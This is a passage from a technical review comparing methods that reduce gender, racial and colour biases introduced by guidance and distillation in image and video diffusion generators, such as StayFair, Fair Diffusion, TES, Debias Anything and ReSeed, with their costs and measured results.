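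StayFair does better on the problem it was designed for. On FLUX.2, it reduced the bias range from 15.9 to 8.4 points. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce an average range of up to about 8 points, so StayFair may have removed most of the shift that guidance causes in this generator.

Finding *α* takes many test images, but once the value is known, generation takes no longer than before. For each prompt, Kim and colleagues try several values at three guidance scales, narrow the search, and then check the best candidates at the other scales. With 100 images per scale, trying six values at the first three scales would take 1,800 images for one prompt on one generator. Picking the value with the smallest measured range also favours values that did well by chance, so a developer should confirm the choice with new seeds.

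A version that needs less computation estimates *α* from ten images, five at the lowest guidance scale and five at the highest. It counts the women in each set and looks up a value that worked for prompts with similar counts. In a test on Stable Diffusion 3 with four prompt templates, it reduced the bias range from 9.9 to 8.6 points, while the full search reduced it to 7.8. Five images are too few to estimate the share of women reliably. If the true share is 80% men, all five will show men about a third of the time. A wrong estimate can even push the output in the wrong direction. The lookup table also depends on full searches for many other prompts, which the developer must repeat for every new generator.

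The direction for race has to be chosen separately for each occupation. Kim and colleagues took the racial group whose share grew most under guidance and the one whose share shrank most, then moved the null prompt along the line between them. On Stable Diffusion 3, this reduced the largest shift between guidance scales only from 20.2 to 16.0 points.

A version for classifier guidance retrains the guiding classifier so that its scores have similar distributions for women and men. When this classifier steered a face generator towards blond hair, the bias range fell from 39.2 to 12.4 points. That range starts at *w* = 0, with about 58% women, so women probably remained at about 70% or less of the generated blond people, compared with 94% in the training data. The method therefore made the association between blond hair and women weaker in the generated images than in the training data, which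 is more than preventing guidance from exaggerating it.

StayFair can also help generators that developers have already debiased by fine-tuning, which may come close to an even split at the guidance scale used in training but move further from it at other scales. In one fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, StayFair reduced the bias range from 19.3 to 9.4 points, while the average distance from an even split hardly changed (14.1 to 13.8).

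### Steering to chosen proportions

Fair Diffusion, a 2023 method, sets the gender each picture should show before generating it. Choosing the gender at random gives an even split, and weighting the choice can give any other share. At every step, the sampler makes extra predictions for texts such as "female person" and "male person", then steers the image towards one and away from the other. These two extra predictions per step roughly double the computation of ordinary guidance.

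Published results for Fair Diffusion conflict. When Kim and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average distance from an even split was only 5.4 points, with a CLIP score of 27.33. The CLIP-guided denoising paper reports almost no benefit on the same generator, with gender imbalance going from 0.73 to 0.79 and racial imbalance from 0.54 to 0.50. Differences in the strength of the edit could explain the conflict, because Fair Diffusion works only if the push towards a gender is strong enough relative to the push towards the prompt. Kim and colleagues found that the method is less effective at high guidance scales for this reason.

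They also combined it with a fixed shift of the null prompt away from the assigned gender, which needs no search. The average distance fell from 5.4 to 3.8 points for Fair Diffusion and from 6.6 to 2.9 for Weak Guidance, while both CLIP scores fell to 27.20.

Assigning a gender to each image at random can distort faces, because some images are already well on the way to showing a woman when the sampler steers them towards male. In *Balancing Act*, Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024) grouped faces by how strongly a classifier rated them as female, then steered them all towards male. The borderline faces changed easily, but the clearly female ones became distorted.

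Their alternative, distribution guidance, steers a whole batch at once. A small predictor estimates each group's share of the batch from activations in the middle of the denoising network. The sampler then adjusts those activations to bring the estimate closer to a share set by the user. Borderline images change first, so most others can keep the gender they would otherwise have had. The predictor needs a few thousand labelled examples, and existing classifiers can supply the labels.

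When d'Audiffret and colleagues ran this method on a generator of celebrity faces, the distance between the actual and target gender shares fell from 0.257 to 0.043, and FID improved slightly, from 54.9 to 50.1. The results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are less clear. In figures that d'Audiffret and colleagues collected from earlier work, the gender distance fell from 0.564 to 0.222, but the racial distance barely changed (0.558 to 0.544) and FID worsened from 120.1 to 151.7 in the gender test. The CLIP-guided denoising paper reports that racial imbalance fell from 0.54 to 0.34 with almost no change in quality. The two comparisons used different occupations, racial categories and reference images, so neither settles how well the method works on a text-to-image generator.

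The CLIP-guided method, Text Embedding Steering (TES), changes the prompt's encoding while the picture is forming. It works in four stages:

1. The generator makes a quick preview from each seed, and CLIP scores how male or female the person looks.
2. The program ranks the previews and assigns half the seeds to each gender, so most images keep the gender they were already closest to.
3. Between 10% and 50% of the way through the run, CLIP repeatedly compares the current estimate of the clean picture with the assigned gender and with the original prompt.
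4. The program adjusts the encoding to improve both matches, with a penalty for large changes.

This intervention reduced the gender imbalance score on Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 0.85 to 0.26 across six occupations. If the score is the difference between the two genders' shares, the majority gender's share fell from about 93% to 63%. Racial imbalance fell from 0.63 to 0.15. A separate classifier labelled the images, so these gains do not rely on CLIP to evaluate a method that uses it.

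Prompt fidelity stayed about the same in that test, but it was measured with CLIP, which the method itself uses. The CLIP score went from 29.90 to 30.08 after gender steering and to 29.49 after racial steering. Without the comparison to the original prompt in stage 3, the score was about 1.4 points lower. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, gender imbalance fell further, from 0.73 to 0.09, and the CLIP score dropped from 29.31 to 28.68. The paper also reports that FID worsened from 275 to 304 in a test with another prompt template on version 2.1. But it lists the same "before" results for that test as for version 1.5, probably through a copying error, so the size of the change is uncertain.

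TES raised the time per image from 3.19 to 37.29 seconds and peak memory from 3.59 to 9.87 gigabytes. At that speed, 100 images would take about an hour instead of five minutes.

Another weakness of TES is that CLIP has to work from a blurry estimate early in the run. Debias Anything avoids this by training a small adapter network once for each generator. The adapter uses the denoising network's internal activations to predict how a vision-language encoder would represent the finished picture. On a face generator steered towards an even split of people with and without glasses, the adapter cut the distance to the target from 0.573 to 0.32. Applying the encoder directly to the blurry estimate cut it to 0.489 at best.

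The operator describes each group in a sentence and sets its share. At every guided step, the program scores each picture in the batch against these sentences. It then assigns the pictures to groups so that each group gets its share and the total score is as high as possible, and pushes each picture towards its assigned group. A second term encourages unusual images, because steering tends to make faces and poses more alike. The generator's weights stay frozen, and the adapter needs no labels for gender, age or race.

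| Attribute, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Distance from an even split, before | After Debias Anything | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.200 | 120.1 | 113.8 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.206 | 120.1 | 110.6 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.195 | 120.1 | 114.7 |

If these scores are Euclidean distances between lists of proportions, the gender result means that one gender's share fell from about 90% to 64%. This test covers only four occupations and one set of seeds. Some methods that use labelled images came closer to an even split on gender and age, though none did well on all three attributes.

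The lower FID is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because d'Audiffret and colleagues compared the output with a reference set they had balanced. More balanced output can therefore score better even if no individual picture improves. The TES paper has the same problem because its reference images come from FairFace, a collection designed to be balanced. The main comparison for Debias Anything also doesn't measure whether the doctors still look like doctors.

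Steering cannot easily produce images that a generator almost never produces without it. d'Audiffret and colleagues report that images of male nurses remained hard to generate with Stable Diffusion. They also found that steering a face generator towards glasses changed the gender mix of the faces it produced.

The operator sets the target in all these methods. d'Audiffret and colleagues warn that an operator who can set a group's share to one half can also set it to zero, and that their method cannot determine which shares are fair. The operator could also use the same control to match the training frequency, for instance 30% women if that is their share of the relevant training images, but the paper's experiments used only equal shares.

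Methods that balance a batch are also less suited to products that generate one image at a time. The Stable Diffusion test of Debias Anything used batches of 100 images, each batch from a single prompt. A quota can't balance a single picture of a doctor, so a service would have to assign groups at random across requests, as Fair Diffusion does.

### Selecting images or repairing the first step

When a fast generator's images have drifted from those of its slow teacher, a developer can generate more images than needed and keep a set that matches the teacher's mix. For DefaultShift-Select, Yin and colleagues label 32 of the teacher's images to estimate how common each colour should be. They then generate 128 images with the fast model, remove those with low CLIP scores, and choose the set of 32 whose mix of colours best matches the estimate.

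| Fast generator | Reduction in colour shift, automatic labels | Reduction, human labels (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 14.8% | 10.3% (2.9–17.8%) |
| DMD2 | 16.8% | 11.7% (3.8–20.6%) |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 44.8% | 35.1% (24.3–46.2%) |

The gains are smaller when measured with human labels, probably because the selection also fits the automatic labeller's mistakes. The CLIP score changed by only 0.001, and other quality tests showed no material loss.

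Running the fast generator with selection takes 65% as much compute as running the slow generator, compared with 15% without selection. These figures appear to exclude the 32 slow-generator images used to set the target, since generating them would take as much compute as producing a set of 32 with the slow generator alone. The saving therefore depends on reusing the target for many more images.

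Yin and colleagues tested selection on colours, but the same procedure could balance genders if the generator draws enough of both. If 10% of a generator's pictures showed women, 128 candidates would include about 13 women, too few for an evenly split set of 32, which needs 16. Getting 16 would take about 160 candidates on average, or about 800 if only 2% of the pictures showed women. Far fewer would be needed if the target were instead to match training data in which 20% of the pictures show women.

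Using the teacher for the first step is more effective for some students. In a test on 20 objects, it reduced the colour shift from 0.297 to 0.160 for SDXL-Turbo and from 0.201 to 0.141 for DMD2. This takes 24% as long as running the teacher throughout, but both networks have to be available. When Tang and colleagues used the teacher for the first step of a student distilled from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the images matched the prompt about as well as before.

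The paper's own method, ReSeed, corrects the student's first step without needing the teacher during generation. The teacher first runs over the part of the path that the student covers in that step. Training then fits small vectors, added inside the student's network during the first step, until the student moves in the teacher's average direction. The original weights stay frozen, and later steps don't use the vectors. Training uses about 8,000 pairs of prompts and starting noises but no images, and generation becomes less than 0.5% slower.

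On the same student, ReSeed raised the diversity score from 0.214 to 0.294, above the teacher's 0.269, which shows that it doesn't just reproduce the teacher's mix of images. The CLIP score fell slightly, from 0.344 to 0.340. On a student of FLUX.1-dev, diversity rose from 0.158 to 0.234 and the CLIP score rose slightly. These scores do not count demographic groups.

The correction can also carry over the effects of the teacher's guidance. When Tang and colleagues raised the teacher's guidance scale *w* from 1 to 10 while training the correction, the diversity score fell from 0.313 to 0.287. A developer could avoid this bias by training the correction at *w* = 1, but the images would match their prompts somewhat less closely.

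ReSeed also made videos more diverse. It raised the diversity score of a four-step student of Wan2.1 from 0.337 to 0.429, compared with 0.501 for the teacher. The match between text and video fell by about 2%, and a score for the amount of motion fell from 0.531 to 0.329, slightly below the teacher's 0.371.

### Reducing sexualised output

If a service uses ReNO to optimise the starting noise for PickScore, turning ReNO off restores the earlier rate of sexualised images, because the method leaves the model's weights unchanged. Switching to a different reward model may help less than expected, because others also increased sexualisation.

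Safe Latent Diffusion, from 2022, was an early attempt to reduce sexual and other unwanted content during sampling. It adds a text description of what to avoid and steers sampling away from that content when the image appears to be moving towards it. Fair Diffusion uses similar additional guidance to control gender.

Many image tools offer a simpler version, the negative prompt, which replaces the null prompt with a description of unwanted content. The two-group formula shows why this could work. In the earlier example, guidance at *w* = 2 raised the target share of sexualised images for "woman" from 6% to 17%, because the share under the null prompt was only 2%. With a negative prompt whose share is 12%, guidance would instead lower the target share from 6% to about 3%.

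By the same arithmetic, a negative prompt about nudity could also reduce the share of women. Suppose women are half the people drawn for "a person eating a pizza" at *w* = 1, but 80% of those drawn from the negative prompt alone. Guidance would then push away from women as well as nudity, and at *w* = 2 the target share of women would fall to 20%. Samplers can miss these targets, but a test of any such method should still count women and men as well as sexualised images.

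Filtering the finished pictures can create a milder form of the problem that filtering training data does. A classifier that wrongly flags pictures of women more often than pictures of men would lower the share of women in the output.

### Costs and results compared

The reductions in this table cannot be ranked against each other because the studies used different generators, prompts and measures. "Distance" is how many points the results were from an even split at the worst guidance scale, and an arrow separates the results before and after the intervention.

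| Method | What it needs | Extra computing | Effect on the skew | Prompt fidelity or quality | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower guidance | Nothing | None; half as much at *w* = 1 | Up to about 16 points on FLUX.2 | Worse at low scales | Unguided model's shares |
| Delayed guidance | A chosen starting step | None | Predicted, not measured here | Composition may suffer | Unguided model's shares |
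| Weak Guidance | Words for each group | Almost none | Distance 32.5 → 12.0, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP 27.61 → 27.38 | Even split |
| StayFair | A search for each prompt | None after the search | Distance 44.3 → 36.0, FLUX.2 | CLIP 28.18 → 28.17 | Unguided model's shares |
| Fair Diffusion | Words for each group | About double | Distance 32.5 → 10.8 in one test, almost no gain in another | CLIP 27.61 → 27.33 | Chosen shares |
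| Distribution guidance | A few thousand labelled examples | Adjustments during sampling | Gender score 0.564 → 0.222, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | FID 120.1 → 151.7 in one test, stable in another | Chosen shares |
| TES | Words for each group | 11.7 times the time | Gender score 0.85 → 0.26, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP 29.90 → 30.08 | Chosen shares |
| Debias Anything | One adapter per generator | Adjustments at 21 of 30 steps | Gender score 0.564 → 0.200, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | FID 120.1 → 113.8 | Chosen shares |
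| DefaultShift-Select | 32 slow images per prompt | Over four times the fast generator's cost | Colour shift down 10–35% | No material loss | Slow generator's shares |
| Teacher's first step | The teacher at generation time | About 1.6 times the student's cost | Colour shift 0.297 → 0.160, SDXL-Turbo | CLIP almost unchanged on another student | Teacher's shares |
| ReSeed | About 8,000 prompt–noise pairs and the teacher | Under 0.5% after training | More variety; group shares not counted | CLIP 0.344 → 0.340 | Teacher's first step |
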